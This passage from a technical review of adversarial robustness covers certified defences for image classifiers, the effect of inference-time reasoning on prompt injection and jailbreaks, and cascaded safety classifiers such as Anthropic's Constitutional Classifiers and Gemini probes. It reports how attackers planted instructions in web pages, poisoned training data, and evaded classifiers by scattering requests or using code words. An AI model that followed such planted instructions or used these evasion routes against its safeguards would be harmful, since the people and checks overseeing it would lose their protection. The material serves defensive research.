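The true worst-case loss lies between the interval loss and the attack loss, so a mixture of the two can come closer to it than either. Melis and colleagues changed the second term so that the network learns to match an adversarially trained teacher's probabilities for the clean image instead of the true label. They tried values of α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on Tiny-ImageNet. Reducing α raised clean accuracy. It also raised certified accuracy at first, but below a certain point certified accuracy fell sharply.

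The table compares their networks with the teachers, which have the same architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Teacher, clean | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, clean | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

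At a budget of 8/255, obtaining the certificates lowers clean accuracy by 20 points. Progress at this budget has also been slow, since plain interval training, a method from 2019, reaches 35.3% certified accuracy. At 2/255, the drop in clean accuracy may be smaller than it appears from the table, since one network in the 2026 verification competition, trained with a similar mixed loss, reached 83.5% clean accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy.

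Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that careful tuning improved most methods, including old ones. They also warn that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results were always worse, so published figures are probably somewhat too high.

These certified accuracies come from a slow verifier, not from the quick interval check. The mixed loss no longer guarantees anything by itself, and many predictions that the verifier can certify would fail the interval check. For six networks trained with the mixed loss, Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of 60,000 checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds each. Those checks alone used about 35 days of computing.

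Most of this time may be unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues reduced the limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 on CIFAR-10, which cut the total for one method from 1,311 hours to 208 and did not change the ranking of the best configurations. They recommend that future methods aim for networks that are quick to verify. A designer who wants a certificate with every prediction needs such a network, so the share of inputs that pass the quick check matters.

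### Limiting how fast the outputs change

Another way to get a cheap certificate is to limit the network's sensitivity. A function has a Lipschitz constant L if changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than L times that distance. Suppose a network's scores have this property for Euclidean distance, and its two highest scores for an input are F₁ and F₂. No change smaller than

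R = (F₁ − F₂) / (√2 L)

can alter the label. The √2 appears because an attack can move both scores at once. If the scores move by a total distance d, the gap closes fastest when the top score falls by d/√2 and the runner-up rises by d/√2, which closes it by √2 d. With scores of 2.0 and 1.3 and L = 1, the radius is 0.7/1.41, or about 0.5. The network computes the scores anyway, so the certificate adds only a subtraction and a division to one forward pass.

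Most ordinary networks have a Lipschitz constant, but its exact value is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a safe upper limit, which is usually far too high. If each of 20 layers can at most double a change, the limit is about a million, even if no input makes all 20 layers double it at once. Designers therefore build every layer with a constant of 1, so that the product is also 1. They often do this with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing distances.

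Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal during training. The first adds a penalty to the loss, which encourages orthogonality but does not guarantee it. The second uses a formula to turn unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix. The designer can usually compute this matrix once after training and store it. The third allows only training updates that preserve orthogonality. In all three cases, the designer must also train the network to produce large gaps between the scores, or the certificates will be valid but tiny.

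Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the last approach in *LipNeXt*. Their program multiplies each matrix by a small rotation instead of adding a gradient step to it. Computing the rotation exactly is slow, but the steps are so small that a few terms of a series are accurate enough. A correction after every epoch removes the accumulated error. Instead of using convolutions, their network mixes information between neighbouring parts of the image by shifting some of its channels by one position, which preserves distances exactly. The table shows results on ImageNet, with a separate network for each radius.

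| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255, clean / certified | Radius 1, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet with artificial training images (2025) | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

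LipNeXt clearly improved both clean accuracy and certified accuracy at radius 1. At the smaller radius, its certified accuracy is only half a point higher than BRONet's when BRONet is trained with artificial images, although LipNeXt did not use such images and might gain from them. LipNeXt is 23 times as large as BRONet, so its single forward pass probably takes much more computation. Hu and colleagues report that the two train at similar speeds, partly because LipNeXt can use less precise arithmetic, but they don't compare prediction times.

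This approach does not yet work for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so there is no limit to how fast the output can change. Researchers have built substitutes for these layers that do have a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

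Rounding also complicates the guarantee, because the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic while computers round at every step. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) corrects for this by bounding how far rounding can move the outputs for any perturbation within the budget. The corrected check still takes only milliseconds per input.

### Reusing parts of a proof

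A designer who wants to keep an ordinary network can prepare parts of the proofs in advance. A verifier that bounds outputs follows a region of possible inputs through the network, and the region changes shape at each layer. If the shape at some layer lies entirely inside one that the verifier has already proved safe for the same label, the rest of the earlier proof applies and the verifier can stop. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced this idea. In its tests on patches and geometric changes such as rotation, up to 95% of proofs matched a stored shape, called a template.

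The percentage of time saved is lower than the match rate, because the verifier has to reach the layer with the templates first. Suppose that layer is a third of the way through the network, every layer takes the same time, and 95% of inputs match. The average check then takes 1/3 + 0.05 × 2/3, or 37%, of the usual time, plus the time spent comparing shapes.

The designer creates the templates from training inputs, often several thousand of them. This assumes that later inputs will produce similar shapes inside the network, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out. An attacker can break the assumption, but an input that matches no template only gets a slower check, never a false certificate. In this respect templates are safer than a network trained to imitate a slow calculation. The time saved varies widely between networks and training methods, according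 to *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026). Its method, FASTCERT, selects which layers should have templates, and uses none if they are unlikely to help.

Verifiers can also reuse work when searching for the largest radius they can certify for one input, which usually involves testing a series of radii. A combination of neuron states that is impossible within a large radius is also impossible within a smaller one, so the verifier can skip it when testing the smaller radius. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports an average speed-up of 1.3 times from this. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) simplifies the network once and reuses the simpler version for many inputs, although preparing it can take a significant share of the time for small networks.

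### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an input, leaves nearly all the work at prediction time. It works with any classifier, including networks too large to verify. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the top class has probability p under it, no change with a Euclidean size below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.98) is about 2. A slightly more general formula in *Position* (2025) also uses the probability of the runner-up. The simpler one assumes the worst, that a single rival gets all the remaining votes.

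Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The program uses a first batch of noisy copies to pick the label. It then counts how often that label comes up in a second, independent batch, and uses a standard statistical formula to turn the count into a lower limit for p that is wrong with probability at most α. The program issues a certificate only if this limit is above one half.

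If all N copies in the second batch agree, the lower limit is α^(1/N). With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, this gives the following radii.

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower limit for p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Using 100,000 copies instead of 100 takes a thousand times as much computation but makes the radius about 2.5 times as large. Extra copies help much less when the classifier is unsure. If the true p is 0.9, the radius cannot exceed 0.64, however many copies the program uses. *RRISE* (2026) cites 2019 experiments by Cohen and colleagues in which certifying one image took about 110 seconds.

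More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also hides more of the image. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that this may reduce accuracy on clean inputs. To limit the loss, designers usually train the classifier on noisy images or put a denoiser in front of it, as in purification.

Smoothing certificates also have a small chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues consider even an error rate below 0.1% unacceptable where security is critical, and say that lowering it would take significantly more copies. When all the copies agree, though, doubling their number N is enough to reduce the error rate α from one in a thousand to one in a million while keeping the lower limit α^(1/N) the same.

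Recent methods try to reduce the number of copies. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the class probabilities, which have far fewer dimensions than the image. They report stronger certificates than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with nearly a tenth of the computation, without training on noisy images. Standard smoothing typically needs tens of thousands of forward passes, so a tenth would still be thousands.

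Other methods surveyed in *RRISE* use fewer copies for easy inputs, or reuse results from a closely related classifier. Another option is to train a second model in advance to estimate the result of the sampling. This would make prediction much faster, but a learned estimate of the radius is a certificate only if there is also a bound on its error.

### Changes outside the budget

Certified radii are small compared with the attacks in most robustness tests. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the smaller Euclidean radius in the LipNeXt results, 36/255, covers a change of 36 of the 255 levels to one colour value in one pixel. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, the same distance is less than a tenth of a level per value. The ImageNet tests of purifiers allowed changes of 4/255 to every value, which can add up to a Euclidean distance of about 6.1. That is 43 times the smaller LipNeXt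 radius and six times the larger one.

Certified networks are also less accurate on clean photographs. The best one in those results classified 57% correctly, compared with about 78% for the ResNet-50 classifiers protected by distilled purifiers. The purifiers offer no guarantee, so the choice depends on whether a proof against very small changes is worth losing about 21 points of clean accuracy. It might be in a system where such changes are the main danger, but is unlikely to be where an attacker can rotate the picture or put a sticker on the object.

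For text, it is hard even to state a suitable budget. One test set in the verification competition used small networks that classify sentences, including questions to medical chatbots. Its designers generated rewordings of each sentence that kept its meaning, converted each to a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A verifier can prove within 20 seconds that every point in such a box gets the right label. But an attacker may think of a wording whose numbers fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover it.

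## Does extra computation at prediction time still add robustness?

Researchers call a classifier a detector if it can decline to label an input when it cannot certify its answer. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that rejecting altered inputs is almost as hard as labelling them correctly if the classifier can do unlimited computation on each input, even though rejecting them looks easier.

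### From a detector to a classifier

A detector is robust at distance d for an original input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within d of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that is robust at distance d/2. The classifier processes an input x' in three steps.

1. It runs the detector on x'. If the detector accepts x', the classifier outputs the detector's label.
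2. If the detector rejects x', the classifier searches all inputs within d/2 of x' for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the label of that input.
3. If no such input exists, it guesses.

To see why this works, suppose the attacker has moved x by at most d/2.

- If the detector accepts x', its label is correct, because x' is within d of x.
- If the detector rejects x', the search cannot come up empty, because x itself is within d/2 of x' and the detector accepts x.
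- Any input that the search finds is at most d/2 from x', which is at most d/2 from x. It is therefore within d of x, and since the detector accepts it, its label is correct.

A detector robust to changes of 8/255 per pixel thus gives a classifier robust to changes of 4/255. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search in step 2 resembles purification because it replaces the received input with a nearby one. It needs to find only one acceptable input, so it doesn't have to average over every possible original, as the aware rule does, and it doesn't require an attack model. But there is no simple way to find that input for a deep network, and an exact search is intractable. A gradient search is faster but may miss the input, in which case the proof no longer applies.

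The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at d/2, a detector can reject x' whenever some input within d/2 of x' gets a different label. This detector is robust at d, but it also rejects clean inputs close to the boundary between two classes. A certified classifier can do this check quickly, but it will reject some inputs that are safe.

Tramèr's construction uses extra computation at prediction time to turn a detector of attacked inputs into a classifier that can label them correctly. Training doesn't change, so the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. The extra computation may not be necessary for robustness, because a different network might be just as robust in a single forward pass.

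Tramèr knew of no way to use heavy computation to make classifiers more robust without more data. Adversarially trained networks could already classify all the attacked CIFAR-10 training images correctly but did much worse on new images, which suggests that they lacked data rather than computation. Tramèr therefore used the theorem to check whether published claims were plausible. If the claims for 14 detectors were true, 12 of them would imply classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector's claimed accuracy of 75% at a Euclidean distance of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance, 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% there. Most of the detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks.

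### Training on the inputs to be classified

A system that handles inputs in batches can do something more drastic at prediction time, which is to train on the batch before labelling it. Learning theorists call this transductive learning. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, studied a learner that receives n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, which an attacker may have altered. It looks for a predictor that meets two conditions:

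- It labels every training example correctly, along with everything within the perturbation budget of that example.
- It gives each test input the same label as everything within the budget of that input, whatever the label is.

The original version of each test input is within the budget, so the predictor must give it the same label as the altered version. The originals come from the same source as the training examples, so a predictor that does well on the training examples should also do well on them. Montasser and colleagues prove that the error rate is at most about

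V log(2n) / n

where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of predictors is. The best guarantee they knew of for ordinary robust training has 2^V in place of V. If V is 10, the factor is 1,024 instead of 10. In return, the new guarantee assumes that some predictor in the family is perfectly robust at twice the budget. A weaker version, for when no such predictor exists, compares the learner with the best predictor at twice the budget.

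Without attackers, a designer could convert such a learner into an ordinary classifier by using some training examples as a mock test batch and adding each new input to it. This fails with attackers because the guarantee limits the total number of errors over a batch in which the attacker has to alter many inputs. An attacker who knows that only one input counts can put all the effort into that one. The learner therefore has to train again for every batch. The known guarantees for ordinary training are much weaker, but nobody has shown that it needs exponentially more data.

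*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines this approach with rejection. In theory, the combination requires a predictor robust at only two-thirds of the budget, instead of twice the budget, although the learner may fail to find one that meets its conditions. In practice, the method runs adversarial training on the training set and the test batch together. It then uses PGD to search around each test input for a small change that alters its label, and rejects the input if it finds one.

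They also tested the method without one or both of its parts. In these figures, rejecting an attacked input counts as a success, and rejecting an unaltered one counts as an error.

| Trains on the test batch | Can reject | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 93.5% | 51.6% |
| Yes | No | 90.0% | 51.6% |
| No | Yes | 97.5% | 72.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 96.7% | 73.9% |

Training on the test batch took far more computation than rejection and added at most 1.4 points. Rejection added over 20 points on CIFAR-10, using a search on each input. It also makes the task easier, so its 73.9% should not be compared with the accuracy of a classifier that must always answer. By Tramèr's theorem, the fair comparison is with a classifier facing half the perturbation budget, and the best one reached about 79%.

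Some of the robustness may come from secrecy. All four versions in the table train with private randomness, so the attacker has to practise on copies of the network. When Palumbo and colleagues let the attacker work on the finished network, adversarial training with rejection scored 63.4% instead of 72.5%. The two networks' training may also have differed in other ways.

Defences that learn from the test inputs take a lot of computation to test. The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021) alternates between altering the test batch and rerunning the defender's whole training procedure on it. Under this attack, two earlier defences of this kind scored only 39.6% and 5.5% on CIFAR-10.

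### Language models that reason before answering

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token takes a forward pass, so longer reasoning means more computation at prediction time. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra computation makes attacks less likely to succeed. They used two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the study's tasks.

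In the simplest tasks, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked section of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as the right answer plus one. Other tasks involved following explicit rules, refusing harmful requests, using web pages that contained planted instructions to answer questions, and classifying images.

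The researchers varied the defender's computation by requesting more or less reasoning. They varied the attacker's resources according to the type of attack, by changing the number of misleading examples in the text, attempts by an automated attacker, gradient steps, or instructions planted in a web page.

Attackers generally succeeded more often with more resources, but when the rule was clear, their success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some tests the rate rose at first, apparently because a model that reasoned very little could not work out the answer the attacker wanted. Longer reasoning also helped the model resist attacks in nearly all the mathematical tasks when the attacker could optimise the numbers that represent its text inside the model. This attack is stronger than any attack through ordinary text, and with enough of these optimised inputs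 it still worked at every level of reasoning tested.

For harmful requests, robustness to a fixed collection of 35 known attacks rose almost steadily as the model reasoned more, but an automated attacker that could rephrase the requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules, since a rephrased request may no longer clearly break them. If so, some of the attacker's successes were not failures of the model.

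Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between showed no steady trend. When the researchers reused attacks that had succeeded at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

Robustness improved least on images. The test used pictures that other researchers had altered to fool a different model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, a later paper by McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), reports that these attacks succeeded 46% of the time against a version of o1 that accepts images, and still succeeded 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

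Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the text experiments on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They stopped each model's reasoning at a set number of tokens, or prompted the model to continue if it finished early. As the limit rose from 100 tokens to 16,000, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. It also kept a secret in its instructions more often, up from about 60% of the time to 80%. The rate of refusing harmful requests hardly changed in any of the models.

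These gains support the main finding of Zaremba and colleagues, but they require much more computation. QwQ-32B generated 160 times as many reasoning tokens to gain 40 points against planted instructions, and would have to do so again for every input.

### Why training may make reasoning more useful

McDonald and colleagues proposed the robustness from inference compute hypothesis (RICH) to explain the poor results on images. According to the hypothesis, extra computation at prediction time helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, because the model can then understand the altered input well enough to apply its instructions to it. Adversarial training brings attacked inputs closer to the training data, so it should increase the benefit of extra computation.

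The test used three models that take both images and text. LLaVA had no adversarial training. FARE's image encoder (the part that converts a picture into numbers for the language model) had light adversarial fine-tuning. Delta2 had adversarial training from the initial training of its encoder onwards.

In one experiment, a PGD attacker changed an image to make the model give a wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. The prompt included a sentence that stated the correct answer and told the model to trust the text over the image. The researchers increased the computation by repeating this sentence. The table shows the average number of attack steps before the model gave the wrong answer.

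| Model | Budget 64/255, no sentence / five copies | Budget 16/255, no sentence / five copies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 6.2 / 7.4 | 5.7 / 7.0 |
| FARE | 6.7 / 9.2 | 18.8 / 27.2 |
| Delta2 | 25.4 / 63.2 | no success in 100 steps |

At the larger budget, the extra text made the attack on Delta2 take 2.5 times as many steps, but it had much less effect on the other two models. McDonald and colleagues also point out that FARE gained more at the smaller budget, where attacked images are closer to its training data. It gained 8.4 steps there and 2.5 at the larger budget, but the relative gains were closer, at 45% and 37%. That difference is weak evidence, since the standard errors at the smaller budget were about 7 steps.

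Repeating a sentence is also a crude substitute for reasoning, and it gives the model the answer. A budget of 64/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to a quarter of its range, so the attack can change what the picture shows. In one example, Delta2 classified a football as a cube only after the attack had made it look like one.

The next experiment is closer to ordinary classification. The models labelled 200 images, either directly or after describing each one. The attacks came from other models, as in the test by Zaremba and colleagues. The first three models chose from 30 labels and the last two from 1,000.

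| Model | Clean, direct / with reasoning | Attacked, direct / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% / 82.0% | 38.0% / 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% / 71.0% | 56.0% / 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% / 72.5% | 62.0% / 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% / 68.5% | 27.0% / 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% / 67.5% | 13.0% / 18.0% |

Reasoning helped the two adversarially trained models about as much on attacked images as on clean ones. The other three gained roughly half as much or less on attacked images as on clean ones. These three included the two largest models, so size alone did not preserve the gain under attack. But with only 200 images, the differences between models are uncertain. LLaVA gained 6.5 points on attacked images and FARE gained 9.5, but McDonald and colleagues tested whether each gain differed from zero, not whether the two gains differed.

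The image encoder of InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length, was also fine-tuned. Thousands of reasoning tokens per image added little robustness before the fine-tuning but improved it significantly afterwards. The fine-tuning took 4,500 batches of 24 images, or about 108,000 images in total, and made the reasoning more useful for later predictions.

A simple model shows why training and reasoning can be complements. Suppose a system classifies an attacked input correctly only if it perceives the input well enough, with probability r, and then draws the right conclusion, with probability a. Its accuracy is r × a. If longer reasoning raises a from 0.6 to 0.9, accuracy rises by 6 points when r is 0.2 and by 24 points when r is 0.8. Adversarial training that raises r from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore quadruples the accuracy gain from the same reasoning.

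Training can also partly substitute for reasoning at prediction time. When McDonald and colleagues fine-tuned the InternVL encoder with more weight on attacked images, the model was more robust with a single reasoning token but gained less from longer reasoning. They suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible gain. The same settings lowered accuracy on clean images.

Extra computation at prediction time doesn't always help a robustly trained classifier. The iterative defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested did not make already robust classifiers any more robust.

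### When longer reasoning does not help

In experiments by Zaremba and colleagues, requesting more reasoning improved robustness on average. But at every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of inputs with the longest reasoning than on those with a typical amount. The researchers think the model was stuck in unproductive loops. Another possible explanation is that difficult inputs cause both long reasoning and errors. An attacker can also deliberately lengthen the reasoning, as *CODE* (2026) describes, or shorten it. One attack that shortened it worked well on o1-mini but much less well on o1-preview.

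Longer reasoning can also do harm when an attacker can read it. Wu and colleagues make a simple probability argument. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the probability that L tokens reveal something is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 1 in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In real reasoning, the risk varies from token to token, but the experiments showed the same trend. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of reasoning texts unaffected by the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose from 100 tokens to 16,000.

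If an attacker wants a classifier to give a wrong label, a bad intermediate step in its reasoning does no damage unless it changes the label. A bad step can do damage on its own if the reasoning contains secrets or the system acts before it has finished reasoning. When Wu and colleagues let models request outside tools in the middle of their reasoning, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. This result is preliminary because the tools were simulated.

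Reasoning may not correct errors that come from training either. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested models trained on data that an attacker had corrupted. For one kind of corruption, the attack became less successful as the reasoning limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but the flawed reasoning returned at 4,096 tokens and above. For another kind, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time at every limit.

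Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine frontier reasoning models by challenging their answers over several turns. Most were significantly more consistent than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them. A defence that relies on the model's confidence had worked for ordinary models but failed for these because long reasoning made them overconfident. Random confidence values worked better than the real ones. A system that uses confidence to decide which inputs need more checking could have the same problem.

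### Applying a rule and perceiving the input

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack: it must separate instructions from other material, a rule must cover the case, the model must know the rule, and it must apply the rule to unfamiliar inputs. Their experiments show that longer reasoning helps the model apply the rule, but they do not address the other three conditions.

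If longer reasoning mainly helps a model apply a rule, that would explain much of the difference between text and images. In the mathematical tasks, the attacker controlled only a section that the model had to ignore. The problem and the rule were intact, so a model that reasoned for longer had all the information it needed. In image classification, the attacker alters the only evidence about the correct label.

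In one example from McDonald and colleagues, three models described an attacked picture of an American coot, a black water bird. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, then chose a label from each description alone. One of the three, LLaVA, described a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" with both short and long reasoning. Another, Delta2, described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude chose the wrong bird with short reasoning but the right one with long reasoning. Across all the attacked images, longer reasoning did not improve the results when the descriptions came from LLaVA.

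Claude could not look at the picture in this set-up. A model with its own image encoder has a similar limitation if it reasons only about the encoder's output. Reasoning cannot recover information the encoder has lost, even if the pixels still show a coot.

Robustness also depends on the form of the computation. Some models reason in hidden numerical states instead of words. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that current models of this kind are generally less robust to altered inputs than models that reason in text, especially when the attacker has full access to the model.

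Spam falls between the two cases. A spammer who adds "seminar" to a message alters the evidence but leaves the sales pitch and the added word readable. A language model could reason that the word doesn't fit the rest of the message and give it less weight, much as the aware rule does by considering possible original messages. These experiments did not test spam filters, so we don't know how much reasoning this would take, or whether a smaller filter trained on such messages would do as well in one forward pass.

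## How can a system save slow checks for the inputs that need them?

A spam system can run a small filter on every message and have a language model reason only about messages that look suspicious or that the filter classifies with low confidence. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade.

### What a cascade costs and what it misses

If the fast check costs c₁, the slow check costs c₂, and the system passes a share q of its inputs on to the slow check, the average cost per input is

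c₁ + q c₂

On handwritten digits, the online defence that Arce and colleagues tested took about 1,500 times as long as a standard prediction. If a system runs a standard prediction on every input and sends 1% of inputs on to the slow check, the average time per input is 1 + 15 = 16 times that of a standard prediction. Sending 50% raises the average to 751 times. Even at 1%, the slow check takes up nearly all the time, so the designer saves far more time by sending it fewer inputs than by speeding up the first stage.

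An attack that the first stage clears never reaches the slow check. If the first stage sends 80% of attacks to it, the system can't catch more than 80%, however good the slow check is. False alarms in the first stage matter less, because they only add computation. In the invented figures below, the slow check catches 95% of the attacks it receives and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate inputs. Attacks are rare enough to ignore when estimating computation.

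| Attacks passed on | Legitimate inputs passed on | Attacks caught | Legitimate inputs blocked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 76% | 0.01% | 16 |
| 95% | 10% | 90% | 0.1% | 151 |
| 99% | 50% | 94% | 0.5% | 751 |

Moving from the second setting to the third catches four more of every hundred attacks but makes the system five times as expensive to run.

An early-exit network is a cascade inside a single network. It has small classifiers attached to some of its layers and stops at the first one that is confident enough. If a 12-layer network classifies 70% of inputs after layer 4 and the rest after layer 12, inputs pass through 6.4 layers on average.

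A cascade that tries several certified classifiers in order and returns the first certified answer may still change its answer within the certified budget, as Mangal, Wang and colleagues proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022). For example, the first classifier may fail to certify its answer for a message, so the system returns the second classifier's certified label, "spam". If the message is altered slightly, the first classifier may certify it as "legitimate", and the system returns that label instead. Both certificates are valid, but each covers only its own classifier. An attack based on this reduced one cascade's accuracy to 11%, although its certificates appeared to guarantee correct answers on 97% of the test set.

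The problem arises only when the stages can give different labels. A designer can safely run a quick check and then a slow verifier on the same network, since both prove something about the same label.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Developers of language models use cascades to block requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's first classifiers for its Claude models checked all traffic. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks,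 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%.

These classifiers examined prompts and responses separately, so attackers could scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking text, or have the model answer in code words that meant nothing without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. It was more robust but needed 50% more compute, so they used a cascade.

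The first stage of their cascade used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade averages 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, as they report, so passing on fewer exchanges could have saved at most the remaining 23%. The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but updating the second-stage model alone reduced compute by a factor of three. Splitting the work into two stages contributed only the remaining factor of about 1.8.

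To reduce the first stage's compute, they used a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the protected model already computes as it writes. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The final system passes 5.5% of traffic to the next stage. Because the first stage adds almost no compute, the system's average compute is about 0.055 instead of 0.43, which agrees with the eightfold reduction they report.

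The probe scores a response while the model is still writing it, but each training label describes a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to score such beginnings as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in the loss to the positions where the probe's harm score was highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not raise an alarm. When the probe passes an exchange on to the classifier, the final score weights the probe's score by 0.55 and the classifier's by 0.45. The errors of the probe and the classifier are less similar than those of two separate classifiers.

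The costs in the table are relative to Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design. A serious jailbreak is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative cost | Harmless and harmful traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found / attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 |
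| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It also reports a refusal rate of 0.05%, an 87% drop from the first generation. Most of that drop came before the cascade, because the newer version of the old design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

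The evidence that the final system is also the most robust is weaker. At the oldest design's success rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions in either the test of the final system or the paid test of the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the paid test later found one for the cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools.

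### Which attacks a cheap first stage misses

Google DeepMind also uses probes, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts an input if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and otherwise asks a language model. The error was lowest when the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged about 8% of inputs. A cheaper setting still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Because the probe costs almost nothing, this implies that Flash judged only about 2% of inputs. These error estimates are highly uncertain.

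The error measure gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. This weighting is reasonable when attacks are rare, but it can hide a weak first stage. The table shows the share of attacks that each classifier missed when used alone.

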